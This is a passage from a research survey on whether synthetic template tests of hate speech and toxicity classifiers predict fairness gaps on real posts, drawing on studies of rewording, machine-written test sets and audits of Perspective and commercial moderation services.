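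Some of the rewordings also change the meaning. "Being [identity] is [adjective]" became "It feels [adjective] to be a [identity] person". With a hostile adjective, the original insults a group, but the new version could be someone describing their own life, so a classifier may be right not to flag it. This can't explain much of the overall change, since the template supplies only 2% of the sentences. The largest template's score for missed attacks more than doubled, even though its variants mostly make minor changes, such as replacing "is a" with "is quite a".

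The other tasks gave similar results. In sentiment analysis, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the conclusion about whether the model favoured one sex. In language inference, switching from active to passive voice reversed the measured gender gap, from −0.114 to 0.175. In masked language modelling, RoBERTa associated 21% of negative traits more with men than with women when the template was "[target] is [attribute]". Replacing "is" with "was" raised the figure to 71%, and replacing it with "can be described as" lowered it to 3%.

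Seshadri and colleagues used only one model, so they could not show that rewording changes which model looks fairest. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) paraphrased or resampled two well-known bias tests, neither about hate speech, and found that the ranking of the models changed.

Newer language models still respond differently when a prompt is reworded, though their bias scores don't always change. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), an experiment on how models rate places, tried four rewordings and found no sign that either model it tested looked less biased only under the original template. But in one setting, reversing the rating scale raised GPT-6 Luna's refusal rate from 10% to 61% when it was asked to rate residents' intelligence.

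Sensitivity to wording also affects tests that swap identity terms, because a swap is a change of wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Without the second figure, the first would look like evidence of gender bias. Even with this comparison, they still found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

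The CTF gap is vulnerable to this problem because it averages the absolute size of each change, so random fluctuations don't cancel out. Wang and Song's $\Delta_g$ is less vulnerable because it keeps the sign of each change, and random errors are as likely to favour a group as to harm it.

### Would more templates help?

A classifier has one error rate for each group on a given platform in a given month, so the real gap between two groups is a single number. If two equally reasonable template wordings give different scores, at most one can match that gap, and the test doesn't show which.

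Wording also limits how well a test can rank classifiers. Suppose several classifiers take the same template test, and write each one's score as $S = T + e$. Here $T$ is the classifier's average score over all reasonable wordings, and $e$ is the effect of the wording the testers happened to choose. Let $G$ be the classifier's real gap between groups. If $e$ is unrelated to $T$ and $G$, then

$$\rho(S, G) = \rho(T, G)\,\sqrt{r}, \qquad r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(e)},$$

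where $\rho$ is the correlation across classifiers and $r$ is the correlation between scores from two independently chosen wordings. If $r$ is 0.5, the test can't correlate with the real gap above 0.71, even if $T$ tracks that gap perfectly.

The obvious remedy is to use more templates. Seshadri and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets and cite HateCheck as a promising example. Averaging over $k$ independent wordings divides $\mathrm{Var}(e)$ by $k$, so using ten wordings raises the ceiling in the example from 0.71 to 0.95.

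However, averaging leaves $\rho(T, G)$ unchanged. If that correlation is only 0.3, ten wordings raise the correlation between score and real gap from 0.21 to 0.29, and a thousand would not bring it above 0.3. More templates make the score stable, but it may still measure the wrong thing. Greater variety could bring $T$ closer to $G$ if the new templates covered the kinds of sentence that people post, in roughly the right proportions. The testers would have to study real posts to know those proportions.

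*Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on the value of extra wordings. It compares three tests that give a language model the start of a text about a group and measure how toxic its continuation is. Across ten older models, such as GPT-2, the tests agreed poorly, with correlations of 0.3 for gender and 0.18 for religion. The researchers then generated 15 sets of paraphrases, but adding more of them did not, on average, make the tests agree better.

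Agreement rose to 0.90 and 0.98 only when Zayed and colleagues searched for the combinations of paraphrases that agreed most. With thousands of combinations and ten models, such a search would find some high correlations by chance. They acknowledge that tests can agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing.

### Trick tests and realistic use

The studies of wording do not compare template scores with how models behave in use. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) came closer for models that generate text. They call standard bias benchmarks "trick tests", meaning contrived scenarios without context, and contrast them with evaluations based on "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects", or RUTEd.

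The trick test gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and recorded how likely it was that the next word would be male ("he", "boy") or female ("she", "girl"). It covered 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female ones. For the realistic tests, the researchers asked for three kinds of longer text about the same occupations: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a description of an imaginary user for product designers, and a short reading exercise for people learning English. They generated at least 30 texts per occupation and task with each model, and counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male.

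They calculated the same three metrics for every test. Let $p^m_o$ and $p^f_o$ be the probabilities of a male and a female result for occupation $o$, let $p^s_o$ and $p^a_o$ be the probabilities of a result that fits or contradicts the stereotype, and let $O$ be the number of occupations:

$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o \left|p^m_o - p^f_o\right|, \quad
\text{skew} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o \left(p^m_o - p^f_o\right), \quad
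\text{stereotype} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o \left(p^s_o - p^a_o\right).$$

The researchers ran the realistic tests on nine models. They had no access to next-word probabilities for GPT-4 and Mixtral, so the comparison with the trick test covers only three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. The table shows the rank correlations between the trick test and each realistic test.

| Realistic test | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
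|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User descriptions | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Someone who used the trick test to choose the least biased of the three Llama 2 models would have been right in three of nine realistic evaluations, as often as by picking at random. With all seven models to choose from, they would have been wrong in all nine, while a random pick would be right once or twice.

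Lum and colleagues also checked whether using more wordings would raise the correlation between the trick-test and realistic results. They averaged Llama 2's trick-test results over ten templates and compared them with the realistic results occupation by occupation, but the correlations remained low.

Seven models are too few to show that there is no relationship. A rank correlation among seven items has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The models also date from 2022 to 2024. The researchers wrote the prompts for the realistic tests themselves instead of collecting them from users, so these tests were not natural text. The researchers say they had not validated the tests for realism.

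The realistic tests did not predict one another either. Their average rank correlations were 0.04 between stories and user descriptions, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between user descriptions and exercises, so a test that is realistic for one use can be uninformative about another. Lum and colleagues conclude that people should test a model for the specific use they have in mind.

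### Bias tests that rank the same models differently

If one established test is a poor guide to realistic use, a buyer may not do better by switching to another, because established tests often disagree. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five language models with three common methods. The first was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. The second used a language model to judge the answers to leading questions such as "Why do women tend to be too dramatic?" The third changed the nationality or gender in a prompt and measured how the sentiment of the response changed.

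On nationality, the smaller Llama 3.1 model came last on BBQ, second with the language model as judge and third on sentiment. On gender, Flan-T5 came first with the judge and last on sentiment. The rankings differed partly because the methods scored different things. In one BBQ item, the speaker says a British friend was rude to the guests at a party, and the model has to say who is a rude guest. Llama answered that the question could not be answered, which counts as an error on BBQ, though such caution could also be considered fair.

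The study is small, and Berrayana and colleagues compared the rankings by eye. The judge was also one of the five models it ranked. Still, rankings that disagree can't all match the models' order in a given use. The disagreement doesn't show which rankings are wrong, or that natural text would give the right order.

In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) found that a model's apparent bias can depend on whether a question concerns one group or asks for a choice between two. On the gender questions in BBQ, they measured Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's preference for stereotyped answers on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is a complete preference. The preference was 0.34 when the model had to choose between two options and about 0.02 in absolute value when it considered them separately. A moderation system usually judges one post at a time, so a forced-choice test could greatly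 overstate the bias relevant to moderation.

### From generated stories to flagged posts

The results on text generation apply only partly to hate speech classifiers. Lum and colleagues compared predictions of the next word after "accountant is" with whole bedtime stories, so both the input and the output changed. A classifier returns a label or score for a piece of text both in a test and in use, so only the input differs. Testers can also count a classifier's errors against the posts' labels, whereas an imaginary accountant has no correct gender. For both reasons, templates could predict a classifier's behaviour better than trick tests predicted the gender of characters in stories.

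When a large language model classifies text from a prompt, its fairness scores can also depend on that prompt. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (2024) reports that changing the prompt can change how models rank on bias. A platform can avoid this problem by testing with the prompt it will use, but it can't assume that a score published for a different prompt still applies.

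The problem of the sentence mix applies fully to classifiers, and it affects natural test sets as well as templates. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, two collections of real posts supported opposite conclusions about OpenAI's service. Old forum comments are natural text, but a short-video platform would need evidence that they predict errors on its own comments. The argument from realistic use therefore favours text from the platform where the classifier will run, and natural text from elsewhere has to pass the same check as templates.

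## The case for making synthetic tests more realistic

Labeling a platform's own posts is expensive, and few of them may mention a given group. Some researchers think testers can do without these posts. Templates are useful because they put every group into the same sentences, but those sentences are stilted. If the stilted wording causes most of the templates' bad predictions about fairness on real posts, a language model could fix the problem by rewriting the sentences the way people really write.

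Rewriting lets a test measure the effect of the group in more lifelike sentences. But as long as every group gets the same sentences, the test can't measure the part of the gap that comes from differences in the mix of sentences about each group.

### Replacing stilted sentences

In GPT-HateCheck, Jin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write new sentences for 24 of HateCheck's 29 tests. A second model discarded sentences that did not fit the test, which left 4,731. Some of these sentences contain accusations specific to one group, so the groups no longer share the same sentences.

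HateBERT, a BERT model with extra training on abusive text, gave the new sentences lower scores. On a scale where 1 means hateful, its average prediction for hateful sentences was 0.91 on HateCheck and 0.77 on GPT-HateCheck. For harmless sentences it was 0.63 and 0.36. A developer testing it on HateCheck would worry mostly about it flagging harmless sentences, but on GPT-HateCheck they would worry more about it missing hateful ones.

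Jin and colleagues did not check which result holds for real posts. Their evidence of realism is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, which was 21.5 for the new sentences and 67.5 for HateCheck's. Low perplexity shows that a text is fluent, but real posts are full of slang and typos, so they may well be less fluent than either set.

Another approach starts from real comments. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite harmless forum comments so that they no longer mentioned a group. The model could make changes that a word list would miss, such as turning "born transgender" into "born left-handed". However, only 62.3% of its rewritten comments about Islam and 36.4% of those about transgender people passed the researchers' checks for fluency and meaning.

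Among the comments about Islam that passed, the rewriting lowered Perspective's toxicity score by 0.15 on average, while swapping Muslim terms for Christian ones lowered it by 0.08. Deleting the Muslim terms lowered it by 0.17, so the larger drop from rewriting does not by itself show that realistic edits reveal more bias. Fryer and colleagues suggest that the swap had a smaller effect because the comments were still about religion. They recommend using generated text to supplement other data, not replace it.

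### Rewriting templates in a platform's style

Quiroga, Bravo-Marquez and Barriere (2025), in *Adapting Bias Evaluation to Domain Contexts using Generative Models*, tested the fix more directly. They chose templates with a slot that a person's name could fill, taking 864 from IPTTS and 144 from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which is used to test sentiment classifiers and has sentences such as "[person] is angry".

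Three open language models then rewrote each template in the style of tweets or Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Each model was given 15 examples from the platform and had to keep the original's meaning and emotion. For example, "[Person] is angry" could become "[person] is losing it fr", where "fr" means "for real".

For comparison, Quiroga and colleagues needed natural sentences with a slot for a name. They searched 8,851 tweets with a program that recognises names and found only 475 they could use. They found 1,101 usable comments among 20,000 from Wikipedia and kept 388. They then filled the slots in all the sets with 50 popular names from each of 38 countries and ran classifiers on the results.

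They summarised each classifier's bias as a vector with one entry per country. Let $s_{gj}$ be the average score of sentence $j$ with names from country $g$, $b$ the average score across all countries, and $N$ the number of sentences. The entry for country $g$ is

$$v_g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - |s_{gj} - b|\bigr).$$

An entry of 1 means that names from that country receive the average score, and the lower the entry, the further their score is from the average. If the templates and the natural sentences give similar vectors, the templates identify the countries whose names the classifier gives unusual scores.

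In the worst case, the vector from the original IPTTS had a correlation of only 0.24 with the vector from natural sentences, so one would account for about 6% of the variation in the other. The worst correlation for the sentiment templates was 0.49. These are minimums over several classifiers and both platforms.

Rewriting generally raised the correlations and reduced the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between matching entries. Quiroga and colleagues chart the improved correlations but do not state their values. For gender, they report only the mean absolute error, which fell in every comparison.

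The more lifelike rewrites also seem to have worked better, at least for sentiment. Real tweets contained 0.37 emojis on average, compared with 0.38 in the sentiment templates rewritten by the model Mixtral and 6.2 in those rewritten by the smaller Llama 3 model. Mixtral's versions best matched the natural sentences. On IPTTS, though, the Llama models did slightly better than Mixtral.

### What the improvement means

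The vector records how far each country is from the average but not in which direction. An invented example with three countries and one sentence per set shows the problem.

| Test set | Spanish names | American names | French names | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | (0.95, 0.95, 1.00) |
| Natural sentence | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.95, 0.95, 1.00) |

The classifier gives Spanish names the highest toxicity score in the template and the lowest in the natural sentence. The vectors are still identical, so their correlation is 1 and the error is zero. A better match after rewriting is therefore weak evidence that the test correctly identifies which groups are disadvantaged.

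The mean absolute error can also fall because rewriting shrinks all the gaps, even if the test is no better at distinguishing between countries. This is plausible here, since the rewritten sentiment templates were longer and a name may matter less in a longer sentence. The correlation is safer because it doesn't change when all the gaps shrink by the same proportion.

Quiroga and colleagues put names from all 38 countries into the same 475 tweets, so most of the "natural" sentences they scored are also synthetic, in that nobody posted them. The experiment therefore shows that rewritten templates come closer to measuring the effect of a name in real contexts. It can't show whether these templates predict error rates on the posts people write about each nationality, because it removes the differences between those posts and compares scores instead of errors.

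Names are also an imperfect stand-in for groups. Someone attacking Mexicans is more likely to write "Mexicans" than a common Mexican first name, and a classifier may score the two differently. Most of the terms in IPTTS, such as "gay" and "Muslim", have no matching set of names, so the experiment can't show whether rewriting improves the test for those groups.

Finally, rewriting may change what a sentence means. Quiroga and colleagues compared the originals with the rewritten versions using a program that rates similarity of meaning, with 1 for identical texts. The average ratings ranged from 0.51 to 0.72. They consider this reasonable, since a change of style also lowers the rating, but they say people still need to check the meaning. If a toxic template becomes a mild complaint, its original label no longer fits, and any error rate based on that label is wrong.

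Even a perfect rewrite in the language of Twitter would keep the original mix of messages. Most of the toxic IPTTS sentences are bluntly hostile, so most of the rewritten ones would be too. Testers would have to write new content to include sarcasm or stereotypes in realistic proportions.

### Hate speech written by language models

Machine-written test sets provide new content. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) made HateBenchSet by giving six language models the same six simple requests, three of them for negative statements, about each of 34 groups. They labelled the answers by hand and removed refusals, which left 3,641 hateful and 4,197 harmless texts. The labellers agreed closely overall (0.85, where 1 is perfect) but much less on texts from the model OPT (0.61), which were often incoherent.

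In PersonaHate, Zhang and colleagues had each of 2,285 imaginary speakers make a positive and a negative statement about each of the 34 groups. Every group therefore gets the same speakers, but the speakers can say different things about each group, which reintroduces an imbalance that templates avoid. In the resulting set, 27.0% of the texts about Jews were hateful, compared with only 3.5% of those about atheists. Zhang and colleagues also provide a smaller set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts for each group.

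The synthetic posts in PersonaHate look realistic to people. Annotators took 59.0% of a sample of them for human writing, compared with 77.5% of real posts from HateXplain. They rated the naturalness of the PersonaHate posts at 4.06 out of 5 and that of the HateXplain posts at 4.47. However, a test set made up of believable posts can still contain them in the wrong proportions.

The labels are a bigger problem. Six programs vote on whether each PersonaHate text is hateful, and the result matched the majority of three human annotators on 87% of a sample of 400 texts. Two of the six are OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, so PersonaHate isn't an independent test of either.

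Machine labels can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the HateBench study and used GPT-5-mini to label new texts. When they checked GPT-5-mini against the human labels in HateBenchSet, its F1 was 0.96 for texts about Christians but 0.75 for texts about Asian people. If a test used such labels, a classifier that was equally accurate for both groups could appear less accurate on texts about Asian people.

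The same study found that GPT-4, which had contributed 321 hateful texts to HateBenchSet, contributed none in the repeat. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS also contributed none. Machine-written tests may therefore increasingly reflect the style of older or less restricted models.

### From machine-written to human-written text

Classifiers usually do better on machine-written hate speech. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 85.3% on the machine-written HateBenchSet but 55.5% on Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of 39,565 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. It scored 79.9% on HateXplain, which is also human-written, so human authorship alone can't explain the drop to 55.5%.

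Part of such a drop can come from F1 itself. A classifier that catches 90% of hateful texts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.90 if half of the texts are hateful, but 0.64 if a tenth are. The two collections also define hate differently. Measuring Hate Speech gives each comment a severity score, so researchers must choose a cutoff to get a yes-or-no label. Zhang and colleagues removed the posts that HateXplain labels offensive but not hateful, which makes the remaining posts easier to classify.

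Newer language models show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested six of them as classifiers, and the table gives the F1 scores in percent.

| Model | HateBenchSet (machine-written) | HateXplain (human-written) | Measuring Hate Speech (human-written) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.2 | 79.3 | 70.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.8 | 82.8 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 88.4 | 83.6 | 62.1 |
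| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1 | 87.5 | 48.0 |

The models differ by at most 2.1 points on HateBenchSet but by up to 22.1 points on Measuring Hate Speech. Their order on HateBenchSet is similar to their order on Measuring Hate Speech (rank correlation 0.71) and exactly the reverse of their order on HateXplain. The differences on HateBenchSet are so small that the order there could easily be due to chance. Someone choosing among these models would learn little from HateBenchSet about how they handle human-written text.

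Older classifiers differed more, but the evidence on their ranking is also mixed. Shen and colleagues report scores for eight classifiers on HateBenchSet and Measuring Hate Speech, and the two sets of scores have a rank correlation of 0.83. When Becker and colleagues repeated the comparison with one classifier replaced by its successor, the correlation was only 0.29. Becker and colleagues also chose new thresholds, and their F1 scores match the formula for hateful texts alone, while Shen and colleagues averaged the scores for hateful and harmless texts.

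Training a classifier on machine-written text can also raise its score more on a machine-written test than on a human-written one. After Zhang and colleagues trained four existing classifiers further on PersonaHate, all four improved on the machine-written HateBenchSet, by 4.4 to 11.4 points. On the human-written Measuring Hate Speech, two improved and two got slightly worse.

### The order of groups

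These comparisons all use overall accuracy, but fairness depends on differences between groups. On HateBenchSet, Llama Guard 3's F1 ranged from 63.5% for texts about straight people to 92.8% for texts about Christians. Zhang and colleagues report no group scores on human-written text, so their results don't show whether F1 would also be lowest for human-written texts about straight people.

Shen and colleagues did compare groups across the two kinds of text. For Perspective, they give the following F1 scores.

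| Group | HateBenchSet (machine-written) | Measuring Hate Speech (human-written) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight people | 0.834 | 0.757 |
| Bisexual people | 0.751 | 0.847 |
| Lesbians | 0.675 | 0.836 |
| Gay people | 0.667 | 0.804 |

Perspective was most accurate for straight people on the machine-written text in HateBenchSet and least accurate for them on the human-written text in Measuring Hate Speech. The other three groups ranked in the same order on both sets. An auditor who used only HateBenchSet would have concluded that Perspective works worse for sexual minorities, the opposite of what the human-written text suggests.

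These results cover four groups and one classifier. Shen and colleagues charted the scores for other groups and classifiers but did not calculate how well the two rankings agreed. They suggest that differences in vocabulary caused the reversal, but they did not test this. Differences between groups in the share of hateful text could also have contributed, since that share affects F1.

The choice of threshold can change group results too. With the new thresholds Becker and colleagues chose, all but one classifier did badly on texts about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, including one whose author was glad to be gay. Becker and colleagues did not find this problem in the original study's results and attribute it to their new thresholds. They do not say which texts they counted, but the machine-written sets contain only about 230 to 320 texts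 per group, so many of the 595 flagged texts were probably human-written. If a tester uses different thresholds for synthetic and natural text, the groups' ranking may change for that reason alone.

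## Whether the two kinds of test find the same groups disadvantaged

The most direct way to check a synthetic test is to run the same classifier on synthetic and natural text and see which groups have the worst scores on each. Borkan and colleagues did this in 2019 with Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scoring service. Later studies have compared more classifiers, though usually on fewer texts.

### Two versions of Perspective

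Borkan and colleagues compared version 1 of Perspective's toxicity model with version 6, then the newest. Version 1 was known to give high toxicity scores to harmless comments containing words such as "gay". Before releasing version 6, Jigsaw added harmless comments containing the affected words to the training data, following the method of Dixon and colleagues. Most of the added comments were short, because the link between these words and toxicity was strongest in short comments.

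The table shows results for eight of the 50 identity terms in IPTTS, the template set used as the synthetic test. A low BPSN AUC suggests that the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences containing the term. A negative-class AEG above zero means that harmless sentences with the term tend to score higher than other harmless sentences.

| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Negative AEG, version 1 | Negative AEG, version 6 |
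|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| heterosexual | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Version 1 did worse than guessing on "homosexual". Version 6 had nearly solved the problem for most terms as measured by BPSN AUC, but the negative AEG had improved much less. Version 6 still scored harmless sentences with "gay" higher than almost all other harmless sentences, but it scored them above toxic sentences less often than before.

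The natural test used the forum comments that Borkan and colleagues had collected and labelled. The researchers analysed comments under 100 characters separately and left out groups with 100 or fewer such comments. They report three main results:

1. The groups with the worst results broadly matched the terms with the worst results on the templates.
2. The real comments revealed more bias, with lower scores and more variation between groups.
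3. Version 6 was better than version 1 for most groups on short comments, but changed much less on comments of all lengths.

Gay and lesbian people were disadvantaged on both tests, but the problem looked smaller on the templates. In short comments about them, version 1's scores for harmless and toxic text overlapped almost entirely, so the model could barely tell the two apart. On the templates, it separated them almost perfectly, with subgroup AUCs of 0.98 for "homosexual" and "gay" and 0.99 for "lesbian".

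The match was weaker for other groups. Borkan and colleagues name Black, Jewish, gay and lesbian people as examples of groups for which the models' scores on real comments were skewed most towards toxicity. On the templates, "black" had an almost perfect BPSN AUC, and its negative AEG was the only sign of a problem. "Jewish" was not among the 20 terms with the worst template results, although "male" and "European" were. A developer who looked for low AUCs on the templates would have found the problem for gay people but missed it for Black and Jewish people.

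The second result may also partly reflect things other than bias. IPTTS sentences are so easy to classify that most terms had AUCs near 1. Real comments are harder, and some have wrong labels, which lowers the AUC for every group even if the classifier treats all groups alike. Some of the variation between groups could also be chance. If a group has 100 short comments, 20 of them toxic, a subgroup AUC of 0.9 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.09.

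The third result fits how Jigsaw changed the training data. Jigsaw had added no harmless comments for Black and Asian people, and the scores for these groups did not improve even in short comments.

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will be able to repeat the experiment on it after that. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to a replacement. In 2021 Perspective handled about 500 million requests a day, and many researchers used its scores to measure toxicity. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from the closure for research that depends on such tools.

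### The order of groups

Hartmann and colleagues' audit of five commercial moderation services allows a similar comparison. They tested Perspective and services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI between March and August 2024, so the current versions may behave differently. Three of their four test sets contain text that people posted: Civil Comments (the forum comments from Borkan and colleagues), HateXplain and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which focuses on stereotypes and implied insults. The fourth, ToxiGen, consists largely of machine-written sentences that express prejudice without slurs.

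Hartmann and colleagues give an AUC for each group on ToxiGen, Civil Comments and HateXplain. Six groups appear in all three: Asian, Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and women. For each pair of test sets, the table gives the rank correlation between these groups' AUCs.

| Service | ToxiGen and Civil Comments | ToxiGen and HateXplain | Civil Comments and HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.94 | −0.20 | −0.43 |
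| Google | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Microsoft | 0.43 | −0.12 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI | −0.39 | 0.09 | −0.81 |
| Perspective | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

On average, ToxiGen's machine-written sentences predicted which groups a service treats worst on a news forum better than real posts from Twitter and Gab did. With only six groups, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and only Amazon's 0.94 does.

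Even the better agreement leaves room for large errors. Civil Comments and ToxiGen also cover Latinx and disabled people. Perspective's AUC for Latinx people was the highest of the eight groups on Civil Comments (0.98) and the lowest on ToxiGen (0.72), though the Civil Comments figure comes from only 130 comments. Google was the only service that did worst on the same group, disabled people, on both sets.

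Hartmann and colleagues found more agreement between the two kinds of test when they measured the effect of identity terms directly. They took 25,738 template sentences from IPTTS and 9,190 real posts from HateXplain, replaced the term for a marginalised group with one for a dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight", and recorded the change in score. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score most overall, and they raised it for every service in both datasets. Terms for Asian and Latinx people had little effect or lowered the score.

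The evidence for this agreement is limited. The templates contained no terms for disabled people, and the HateXplain sample had only 45 posts with terms for Latinx people. Harmless posts, on which identity terms generally had the larger effect, were also scarce. Of the 4,140 HateXplain posts with terms for Muslims, 97% were hateful, leaving about 120 harmless ones.

Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer's *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier version of the audit, also found the strongest effect for LGBTQIA+ people on both IPTTS and a second set, MegaSpeech. The paper calls MegaSpeech "non-synthetic", but also says that its makers used generative AI to diversify it. The result is therefore better evidence of agreement between two synthetic sets than of agreement between synthetic and natural text.

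The two kinds of measurement can also disagree on the same posts. On HateXplain, OpenAI's and Amazon's services had their highest AUCs for LGBTQIA+ people, yet swapping the terms showed a bias against them. These results can both be true if, for example, a classifier adds 0.1 to the score of every post about gay people. Hateful posts about them still score higher than harmless ones, so the AUC can remain high, but more harmless posts will cross the threshold for deletion.

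Templates therefore seem able to identify a group whose name strongly raises a classifier's scores. They did this for gay people in both experiments, and real text confirmed the result. They are much less reliable for ranking all the groups, especially when the ranking depends on error rates as well as the effect of a word. Other evidence also suggests this, including the low correlations that Quiroga and colleagues found for names from different countries.

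### The size of the gap

Borkan and colleagues found more bias in natural text than in templates, but this is not a general rule. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, built a synthetic test set from a natural one and found that most gaps shrank.

The researchers trained three language models, ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, to detect toxicity in forum comments published by Jigsaw. They then measured gaps between marginalised and other groups for gender, race and religion. In the natural test set, groups differed in how many comments mentioned them and in the share of those comments that was toxic. To remove these differences, they copied the comments about each group and replaced that group's terms with those for the other groups. For example, comments about White and Asian people also appeared in a version about Black people. The resulting set had 55,476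 comments.

The table gives each gap on the natural set, then on the swapped set. The true positive rate is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags as toxic.

| Attribute | Model | False positive rate gap | True positive rate gap | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | ALBERT | 0.001 → 0.006 | 0.081 → 0.038 | 0.025 → 0.003 |
| Gender | BERT | 0.002 → 0.008 | 0.111 → 0.036 | 0.026 → 0.009 |
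| Gender | RoBERTa | 0.007 → 0.004 | 0.084 → 0.031 | 0.017 → 0.011 |
| Race | ALBERT | 0.007 → 0.008 | 0.044 → 0.0016 | 0.003 → 0.018 |
| Race | BERT | 0.008 → 0.015 | 0.017 → 0.002 | 0.048 → 0.025 |
| Race | RoBERTa | 0.014 → 0.003 | 0.127 → 0.011 | 0.028 → 0.021 |
| Religion | ALBERT | 0.019 → 0.009 | 0.060 → 0.108 | 0.042 → 0.020 |
| Religion | BERT | 0.016 → 0.008 | 0.027 → 0.062 | 0.051 → 0.012 |
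| Religion | RoBERTa | 0.027 → 0.021 | 0.030 → 0.160 | 0.037 → 0.027 |

Elsafoury and colleagues summarise this as an improvement in fairness on the balanced set. But the classifiers were the same, so only the measurement had changed. Of the 27 gaps, 19 became smaller and eight became larger. The true positive rate gap for religion grew in all three models, and RoBERTa's became more than five times as large.

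The choice of test set would have changed a developer's priorities. The largest true positive rate gap on the natural set was for gender in ALBERT and BERT and for race in RoBERTa, but on the swapped set it was for religion in all three models.

One explanation for the larger gaps is that differences in what people write can hide the effect of an identity term as well as exaggerate it. Suppose a classifier tends to miss attacks on one religion, but people attack that religion in unusually blunt language, which is easier to catch. The gap on real comments would then be small. Testing the classifier on sentences that differ only in the religion they name would reveal the weakness.

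The swapping may also have introduced errors, since an attack based on a stereotype about one religion may make little sense about another. The gaps are absolute values, so they don't show whether the same side fared worse on both sets. Many of the false positive gaps are well below one percentage point, and the results table gives no margins of error.

The choice of test set also affected a research conclusion. Elsafoury and colleagues compared the gaps with scores from CrowS-Pairs, which tests for stereotypes in the language models on which the classifiers are built. The correlation was consistently positive on the swapped set but not on the natural one, where they found no consistent relationship. They suggest that earlier studies found no link because they used unbalanced test sets. The evidence is weak because it comes from only three models, but it shows that the two kinds of test set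 can support different theories about where unfairness comes from.

In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, even the overall error rates differed greatly between test sets. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, but only 20.9% of those in Civil Comments and 20.6% in HateXplain. A platform that used the ToxiGen rate to forecast how many hateful texts Perspective would miss on a forum like Civil Comments would have predicted more than three times the actual number.

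Machine authorship was probably not the only cause. Like ToxiGen, the Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on implicit hate, but people wrote its texts, and Perspective still missed 55.0% of the hateful ones. Amazon's service missed 51.9% on ToxiGen and 25.1% on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, compared with 8.1% on Civil Comments.

A tester can't correct for these differences by multiplying every synthetic gap by the same number, because some gaps in Elsafoury and colleagues' experiment were larger on the natural set and others on the swapped set, even for the same classifier. The evidence doesn't support using a synthetic score to forecast the size of a gap in real text.

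### The ranking of classifiers

*AMI @ EVALITA2020* (Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, 2020) describes a competition that compared more systems than these studies did. It was held in 2020 at the Italian evaluation campaign EVALITA, and teams built classifiers to detect misogyny in Italian. One part ranked systems by how well they detected misogyny and aggression in 1,000 tweets. The other part tested fairness with 1,908 template sentences as well as the tweets. The templates combined terms for women, such as "wife", "girlfriend" and "grandmother", with phrases such as "should be protected" and "should be killed".

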